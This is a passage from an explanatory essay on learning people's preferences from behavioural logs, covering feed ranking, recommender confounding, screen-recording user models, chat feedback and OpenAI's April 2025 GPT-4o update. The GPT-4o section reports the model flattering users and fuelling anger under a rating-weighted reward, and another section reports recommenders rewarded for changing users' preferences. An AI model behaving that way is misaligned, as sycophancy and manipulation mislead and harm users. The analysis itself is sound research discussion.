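The detailed function includes a separate number for every stretch of road, and some of these numbers do not measure preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the learner gave it a large extra reward. This reward improved the predictions only because it cancelled the error in the map, so it isn't evidence that drivers especially like that road. The researchers acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really want.

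Traffic can mislead the learner in the same way. The model used travel times estimated from past traffic, so if drivers avoid a street because of a burst water main, they will appear to dislike the street. The app was also giving directions during these journeys. Many drivers presumably took the route it suggested, so their choices partly reflect Google's own recommendations.

### What Twitter's ranking did

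Someone scrolling through a feed has no destination that could explain why they read one post and skip another. Social media companies usually assume that people engage with what they want to see. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what 806 users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each user. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, so that both sets reflected the same choice of whom to follow. They showed each user all the tweets in random order and asked what emotions each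 tweet expressed and whether the user wanted to see more like it.

The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking in standard deviations, which measure how much the most recent tweets varied on each question.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
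| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People therefore liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets this way. Someone who inferred preferences from time spent would have concluded that the ranking gave people what they wanted, including the political tweets they wanted.

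The survey itself could be the misleading measure if people say they disapprove of anger in order to sound respectable. Milli and colleagues provide some evidence against this. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they built a new timeline of the ten that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility than Twitter's timeline, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. People who only wanted to sound respectable would probably have rejected attacks on the other side too. The researchers caution that with only about 20 tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

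### Impulse and considered preference

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how engagement can differ from satisfaction even if a company only wants to please its users. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

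Their model divides a visit to a platform into two phases. In the first, the user still wants to be there. Each post is worth v to her and takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. After each post, she wants to continue with probability q. The second phase begins when she has had enough. She would now like to leave, but after each post there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next. These extra posts are worth nothing to her and still cost W each. On average:

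posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

If the expected satisfaction is negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose W is 1 and the company starts with posts that are worth 2 each, hold her interest with probability 0.8 and have no impulsive pull. The company then tries some changes.

| Change | v | q | p | Posts viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
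| None | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some impulsive pull | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong impulsive pull | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Very strong impulsive pull | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |
| Some impulsive pull and better posts | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The company can see how many posts the user views but not how satisfied she is. When that number rises from 5 to 9, she may be much happier or barely better off than if she had stayed away. As posts become harder to resist, she views more of them until she suddenly quits. The fifth row shows why a company shouldn't simply remove everything that appeals to impulse, since some posts are both harder to resist and more worthwhile.

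Impulse always pushes this user towards another post, so a learner that uses the softmax rule will infer she values the extra posts. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this error by assuming that the user's considered preferences are her real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that a normative assumption, and the clicks cannot confirm it. Someone who thinks the pleasure of idle scrolling also counts would calculate her satisfaction differently.

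People can also take the same recorded action for opposite reasons. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values that an AI model identified in posts. According to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*, people generally liked and reposted what agreed with their values, but often replied to posts to argue with them.

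Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?* reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein told reporters the algorithm gives them much more weight than likes. If a reply counted 20 times as much as a like, seven angry replies would outweigh 93 likes. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch between the feed and people's values. However, Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, as agreeing that angry replies had led people to see more content of that kind. He said the company had since changed how it uses replies, by favouring posts from friends.

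### When the system chooses what people see

A feed's log also depends on the algorithm that filled the feed. Suppose a video site shows a man 90 cooking videos and 10 history videos, and he clicks on 27 cooking videos and 6 history videos. He probably prefers history, because he clicked on 60% of the history videos and only 30% of the cooking videos. His log has more than four times as many clicks on cooking because the site showed him nine times as many cooking videos.

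IRL avoids this mistake if the log includes what was on the screen, because each term P(a|s,R) takes the available options into account. It does not help with videos the site never showed him. It can also fail if the site chooses what to show using information the observer lacks. For example, if the site has learned to show him history only on Sunday evenings, when he has time for it, the 60% is weak evidence of what he would watch on a Monday.

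The order of the recommendations also matters. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulates users who choose partly by what they already know they like and partly by how high the system ranks each item. An observer who ignores the ranking will mistake its influence for the users' taste. If the system then learns from those choices, it will recommend the same items even more strongly.

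Companies can separate the two influences by randomising what people see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, which replaced randomly chosen recommendations from outside that category. Because users were assigned to groups at random, their tastes and free time cannot explain the differences between groups. The researchers used the experiment to check a model that estimates the effect of recommendations from ordinary logs. Randomisation can show how much a recommendation changes what people watch, but not whether they were glad they watched it.

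### When the system changes what people want

Even a perfectly randomised log may describe preferences that the system helped to create. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model to include this. They give the person a changeable mental state, θ, which determines the reward function, and write the transition function as:

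T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here a is the system's action, so showing someone a post can change both the situation and what the person will want next.

In their example, a user at first hates conspiracy theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. Showing him 30 gives a total of 2,800, from one reaction of −100 and 29 of +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen, roughly as a recommender trained on long-term engagement does, scores highest by converting him. An observer who assumes his preferences never changed will see 29 enthusiastic reactions out of 30 and conclude that he loved conspiracy theories all along.

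Judging everything by the user's original preferences would protect this man, but it would also trap someone who started out as a conspiracy theorist and might otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whether the earlier or later self's preferences count. They find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. They also note that we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. The same numbers would fit a man who dislikes opera until he has heard some, and in his case the influence is educational.

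In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that switching the other way had no comparable effect among the nearly 5,000 participants. Turning the algorithm off therefore would not have recovered the opinions people held before they used it. This may also explain why earlier experiments at Meta, which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

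A short-lived change in behaviour can also have lasting effects through the recommendation algorithm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with. The recommender learned from this and kept showing them a different mix of content after the campaign ended, which made the platform more engaging. The paper suggests that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover preferences that their usual recommendations never reveal.

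### Finding an independent measure

Deployed systems provide evidence that no laboratory can match, because they record millions of people making real choices, such as how to drive somewhere they need to go. But a company usually tests an inferred preference by how well it predicts more of the same behaviour. Google's researchers, for example, checked whether drivers took the predicted route, not whether they would have preferred another one. This limitation matters more for social media feeds than for routes, because few people regret the route they took, while many say they regret the time they spent on feeds.

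Milli and colleagues describe one remedy, a method by Agarwal and colleagues that uses return visits to judge whether recommendations serve people's considered preferences. The model of impulse shows how this could work. In two rows of the table, the user views 9 posts, but her satisfaction is 1 in one row and 9 in the other. Suppose the value of her time elsewhere, W, varies evenly between 0 and 2 from day to day. With the strong impulsive pull, a visit is worthwhile only when W is below 1.11, so she opens the app on 56% of days. With longer-lasting interest, she opens it every day. Her visits are equally long in both cases, so it is their frequency that distinguishes the two. However, the model assumes that opening the app is always a considered choice, and many people do it out of habit.

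Another remedy is to ask people what they want, as Milli's team did and as developers of chat assistants do when they collect ratings. Answers are scarcer than clicks, so Milli and other colleagues earlier developed a method that counts passive engagement only as far as it matches and helps predict what users say they want. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise suggest combining a model of impulse with a little additional data.

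Surveys also reach people who contribute little to the logs, which contain far more clicks from the heaviest users than from anyone else. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. The poll doesn't show whether the heaviest users use social media more because they like the algorithm or have come to like it through use.

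*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange their own news feeds, then compared these with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The young adults' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, so using engagement to predict the order they wanted was, on average, worse than guessing at random. Unlike Milli's timelines, the feeds they arranged did not reduce people's exposure to the other political side, which suggests that the earlier result may have depended on the small pool of tweets.

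*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested whether people like the feeds they ask for by interviewing them about what they wanted to see, building feeds from the interviews and letting the same people compare them with a baseline feed. They preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. When people specified what they wanted through a structured manual procedure instead, the result was close to even, at 33% to 28%, so the way researchers ask makes a difference. Because the better feeds came from interviews, they are evidence for interviewing people but not for inferring preferences from clicks.

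## Screen recordings and chat logs as evidence of preferences

A single app's log leaves out most of what its user is doing. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a cheap trip to Chicago may have a wedding invitation open in one window and a bank statement in another, and a recording of the whole screen would show both. Programs that used such recordings once needed a separate design for each app. Language models that process images can now use raw screenshots, and similar models can search chat logs for messages where people complain or say thank you.

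### A written profile of one person

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a system that turns screenshots into a list of statements about the person at the computer. They call this list a general user model. The system works in five steps:

1. Software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a vision-language model describes what is on the screen and what the user did.
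2. A language model judges whether the user would expect the system to keep this information, and blocks items such as a bank password.
3. The language model writes a reason, then a statement about the user, called a proposition, and then a confidence from 1 to 10. It also estimates how quickly the proposition will go out of date.
4. A search finds earlier propositions on the same subject, favouring recent ones.
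5. The language model compares the old and new propositions, along with the evidence for each, and rewrites them with new confidences.

In one example, a user switches between a paper he is writing and a video about ice cream. The system generates the proposition that he sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. When he later sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it generates a second proposition, also with a confidence of 6. It then produces a revised proposition that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, with a confidence of 10.

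The language model writes these numbers directly, without calculating them. Under Bayes' rule, two independent pieces of evidence that would each raise a probability from 50% to 60% would together raise it to only 69%.

Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses the profile to offer help. One participant enjoyed planning his own travel, according to his profile, so Gumbo gave him ideas for his honeymoon instead of a complete itinerary. Another participant watched video game streams. Gumbo inferred which characters interested him from where he paused and replayed the video, then recommended other streamers who played those characters.

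### How accurate the profiles are

The researchers first tested the system on email. Each of 18 people supplied 200 recent messages and judged ten of the resulting propositions. They rated 76% as correct, including all those with the highest confidence. In a second test, five people let the system record their screens for five days.

The researchers measured the quality of the confidences with the *Brier score*, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct proposition and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. The last column shows what a program would score if it gave the overall accuracy as its confidence for every proposition.

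| Test | People | Rated correct | Brier score | Score for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 18 | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Screen recordings | 5 | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Shaikh and colleagues describe both results as well calibrated, but the email score is barely better than a program would get by giving every proposition the same confidence. The score for screen recordings is worse than the 0.25 a program would get by always answering "50%". Most of the error came from giving true propositions too little confidence. This is safer than giving false ones too much, but it makes it hard for an assistant to tell which propositions to act on.

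It is also unclear how well the accuracy measures what the system learned. Participants accepted propositions that most people would accept about themselves, such as that they valued their privacy or knew that investments can lose money. One participant suggested using the system instead of zodiac signs, but people often find their horoscopes accurate too. Showing each participant a stranger's profile and counting the propositions they accepted would be a useful check. The researchers compared the full system only with simplified versions of itself, which had processed the same emails and were about equally accurate.

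Another participant's profile contained an interest that the system had inferred from a phishing email with fairly high confidence. The system treated the email as evidence about the participant, although it reflected what a fraudster hoped would attract a reader.

### A prior that nobody wrote down

In IRL, a researcher must specify the transition function T, the prior P(R) and a rule for how people choose. Shaikh and colleagues specify none of these. A language model has a rough substitute for all three because it has learned from text what usually happens when people ignore wedding invitations or overdraw their accounts, and why they do so. These systems put into practice Russell's idea of a prior learned by reading.

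This approach avoids several difficulties described in earlier sections. Researchers don't have to list the possible goals in advance, as they did when they asked whether Emily wanted a cupcake or a wine glass. A proposition can also describe a false belief. If a man checks a café's opening hours after finding it closed, a language model can propose that he expected it to be open, even though nobody has designed a model of his beliefs about cafés.

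However, it becomes difficult to tell how much of a conclusion came from the record. Bayes' rule separates the two sources:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × [P(record | proposition true) ÷ P(record | proposition false)]

Suppose a system is 90% confident that a student is short of money. It may have started at 50% and then processed a bank statement that is nine times as likely if the student is short of money as if not. Or it may have started at 90%, because many texts describe students as poor, and found nothing relevant in the record. The profile would show 90% in both cases, but only the bank statement is evidence about this student. One proposition in the paper, that the user "needs to budget as a Ph.D. student", gives his occupation as the reason.

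Well-calibrated predictions can still be stereotypes. If 80% of students are short of money, a program that predicts this for every student with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.16, slightly better than the system's score on email, yet it is wrong about every student who is not short of money.

With a written prior and transition function, a researcher can change one assumption, such as the chance of reaching the bakery by each path, and calculate how the answer changes. A researcher using a language model can only change the input, for example by removing the bank statement or replacing "student" with "banker", and see whether the proposition changes. These tests are worth doing, but they examine one assumption at a time, and a newer version of the model may behave differently.

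The system stores a reason and the supporting screenshots with each proposition, so users can inspect and correct it. This helps most with facts. A user can easily correct a profile that names the wrong employer, but may find it harder to judge a proposition about why he avoids his colleagues. Such a proposition depends on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A language model learns these from the human writing it was trained on, and nobody has listed them.

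### Predicting what someone does next

Stereotypes are easier to detect if a system must predict a particular person's behaviour. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone recordings from 20 people, with 1.9 million screenshots and about 1,800 hours of use. A vision-language model converted the screenshots into 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as snoozing an alarm. These descriptions contain errors. The phone recordings had no log of clicks and key presses, and in a small test on computer recordings, descriptions made without such a log scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to human descriptions.

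LongNAP predicts a person's next 8 actions from their last 16. It first writes a guess about what the person is doing and uses the guess to search its notes on the person's past. It then writes a better-informed explanation and a prediction. During training, a language model scores the prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the person did. Training reinforces the explanations that led to better predictions, and the system adds the best ones to its notes.

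LongNAP scored 0.38 on average when it trained on data from the person it was predicting. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 0.27 when it received examples from the person's past. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means getting the activity right and some details wrong. In the tenth of cases where LongNAP was most confident, this rose to 26%.

The researchers also trained a version on ten people's recordings and tested it on five other people. It scored about 0.26 on average, while versions trained on those five people's own recordings scored 0.38. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have covered different weeks, but it suggests that a person's own recordings contain information that the model did not learn from other people's.

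LongNAP's explanations improve its predictions. Without them, the average score for the five people fell from 0.38 to 0.30. But an explanation can lead to the right prediction and still be wrong about the person's motive, like the theory that the man with 99 boring days enjoys boring tasks. Shaikh and colleagues leave testing the explanations' accuracy to future work.

The researchers also warn that acting on a correct prediction can be unhelpful. If LongNAP correctly predicts that someone will put off writing a paper, an assistant that acts on the prediction will help them put it off. They released a simple assistant of this kind, SleepWalk, which passes the predicted actions to a program that carries them out.

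The earlier paper on general user models gives a similar example, in which someone cancels meetings with an academic adviser to make time for ice cream. In a footnote, its authors disagree about whether helping with this would be a mistake, because the first author believes that their real self would enjoy procrastinating. As with Bob the smoker, screen recordings could not settle the disagreement, however many there were.

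### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Chatbot users often comment on the answers they get, for example by writing "No, I wanted a table". These comments are *implicit feedback*, meaning evidence of preference that people leave without being asked. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for such comments in a public collection of conversations. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the 223 conversations they sampled.

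| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Said the answer was wrong and how to correct it | 18 |
| Said only that the answer was wrong | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the chatbot | 9 |

The researchers then used a language model to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from the full collection. It found about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. Users have more reason to complain than to thank the chatbot, because a complaint may get them a better answer, so this ratio doesn't show how many answers were good or bad. The extraction was also unreliable. In the sample labelled by hand, only 43% of the passages the model picked out were real feedback, and it found 58% of the real cases.

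Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 8,400 chatbot answers that users had praised. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its answers better than the original model's 78% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the model on an equal number of randomly chosen answers, the figure was 75%, so selecting praised answers accounted for at most a small part of the improvement.

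Complaints contain more detail about what the user wanted. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found them in about 13%. GPT-4 then summarised what each user seemed to want, such as shorter answers, and wrote a new answer to match. This produced 20,281 pairs of answers for training, with the new answer treated as the better one.

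The users never saw these new answers, so the dataset records a preference that GPT-4 attributed to them. GPT-4's labels agreed with human experts' labels fairly well for satisfaction (0.69) and less well for dissatisfaction (0.50), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a check of 500 pairs, GPT-4 judged that more than 70% of its new answers matched the users' preferences better than the old ones, but it used its own summaries as the standard. Its instructions also required the new answers to be safe, even when users wanted something harmful.

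### Training on real conversations

Later work found that both praise and complaints can mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some users praise a chatbot for agreeing to break its safety rules, often to encourage it to go further. Rewarding praised answers would therefore train a system to give more answers that break its rules.

One study tested whether users' complaints help a model improve on poor answers. A newer, stronger model wrote one answer from the original question, the poor answer and the user's complaint, and another from the question alone. A separate scoring model preferred the complaint-based answer 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it was not. The complaint therefore gave the stronger model no advantage, even by the user's own stated standard. Training on complaint-based answers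 improved results on short test questions, but not on longer and more complex ones.

Some follow-up messages are not feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method in which a model reassesses its answer in light of the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks for the product of 27 and 4. The second message is unrelated to the email, and the method correctly learns almost nothing from it. But a user who changes the subject may be satisfied with the email or may have given up on it.

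*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines users' comments with their long-term conversation histories. It reports clear improvements when it measures results separately for each user, a better test than averaging over all users.

### What edits reveal

When someone rewrites a chatbot's draft, the log contains both the draft and a version they liked better. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". The system stores this description with the document and uses it when a similar document comes up. Users can read and correct the description, unlike a reward function with millions of parameters.

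Gao and colleagues tested the method on 200 summaries and 200 emails. It led to fewer edits than the methods they compared it with, and the descriptions resembled the true preferences. However, GPT-4 simulated the user, following preferences the researchers had chosen in advance. It checked every draft and edited any that did not meet the preferences. Real users are less diligent, and they also edit drafts to correct facts or add news that arrived after they requested them.

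The method assumes that its inferred preference is correct if the user makes few or no edits. Suppose half of its drafts suit the user, who leaves those alone and edits only 40% of the others. An unedited draft then has a 63% chance of suiting the user. The chance is 100% for the simulated user, who edits every unsuitable draft.

A machine can learn from an edit by treating it as a comparison between two texts, as an example to imitate, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of rewriting. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) begins a theoretical analysis of algorithms that learn in these ways.

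### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

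OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more specific and more cautious. The update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of these changes may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the problem. OpenAI reported no test that removed only the ratings, so its account does not show how much of the flattery they caused.

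A useful signal can have this effect if it is given too much weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.8 to 6.3. If they make up more than 40%, the flattering answer scores higher.

OpenAI had tried the update before release on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test designed to detect flattery and released it because of the users' positive response. It later called this "the wrong call". A larger trial measuring the same reactions would probably have made the case for release look stronger. As with social media feeds, the company had measured users' immediate reactions, and it said afterwards that it would give much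 more weight to their long-term satisfaction.

### Consent to recording

A screen recording can contain private messages, medical results and bank balances, so people who agree to be recorded are unlikely to be typical. The five participants in the general user model study knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance. One of them said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Recording can also affect behaviour. Another participant wondered at first whether to be careful about what they said, but stopped worrying after a day.

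An employer can record its own staff instead of relying on volunteers. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reported that in April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record their work for AI training. According to a Reuters report carried by China Daily (2026), the software captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional snapshots of the screen. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, describes a future where AI agents "primarily do the work".

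A Meta spokesperson said the company would use the data only to train AI, not for surveillance or performance reviews, according to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. EMARKETER's *Meta turns employee behavioral data into a competitive AI resource* cites a Business Insider report that employees cannot opt out, and adds that some objected on the company's internal network.

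Workplace screen recordings with logged keystrokes are better data for training agents than video alone, because video labellers often miss keystrokes. But they are weaker evidence of what the employees want. Someone who spends the afternoon on expense claims is doing what the job requires, and someone who knows the computer is recording may use a personal phone for everything else.

Recordings also include people who never agreed to take part. In the email study, one participant was surprised that the profile named some of her friends. Participants flagged 7 of the 180 propositions from the full system as privacy violations, even though the system had already screened the emails. During the screen recordings, the system assumed that one participant would not mind it storing information on sensitive topics because the participant had discussed them with other people.

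Shaikh and colleagues recommend running such systems on the user's own computer or private servers, which reduces the risk of leaks but does not obtain consent from the user's friends. Software could also delete sensitive material before a language model processes it, but this would remove some of the best evidence, because some of the choices that reveal most about people's values concern their money, health and relationships.
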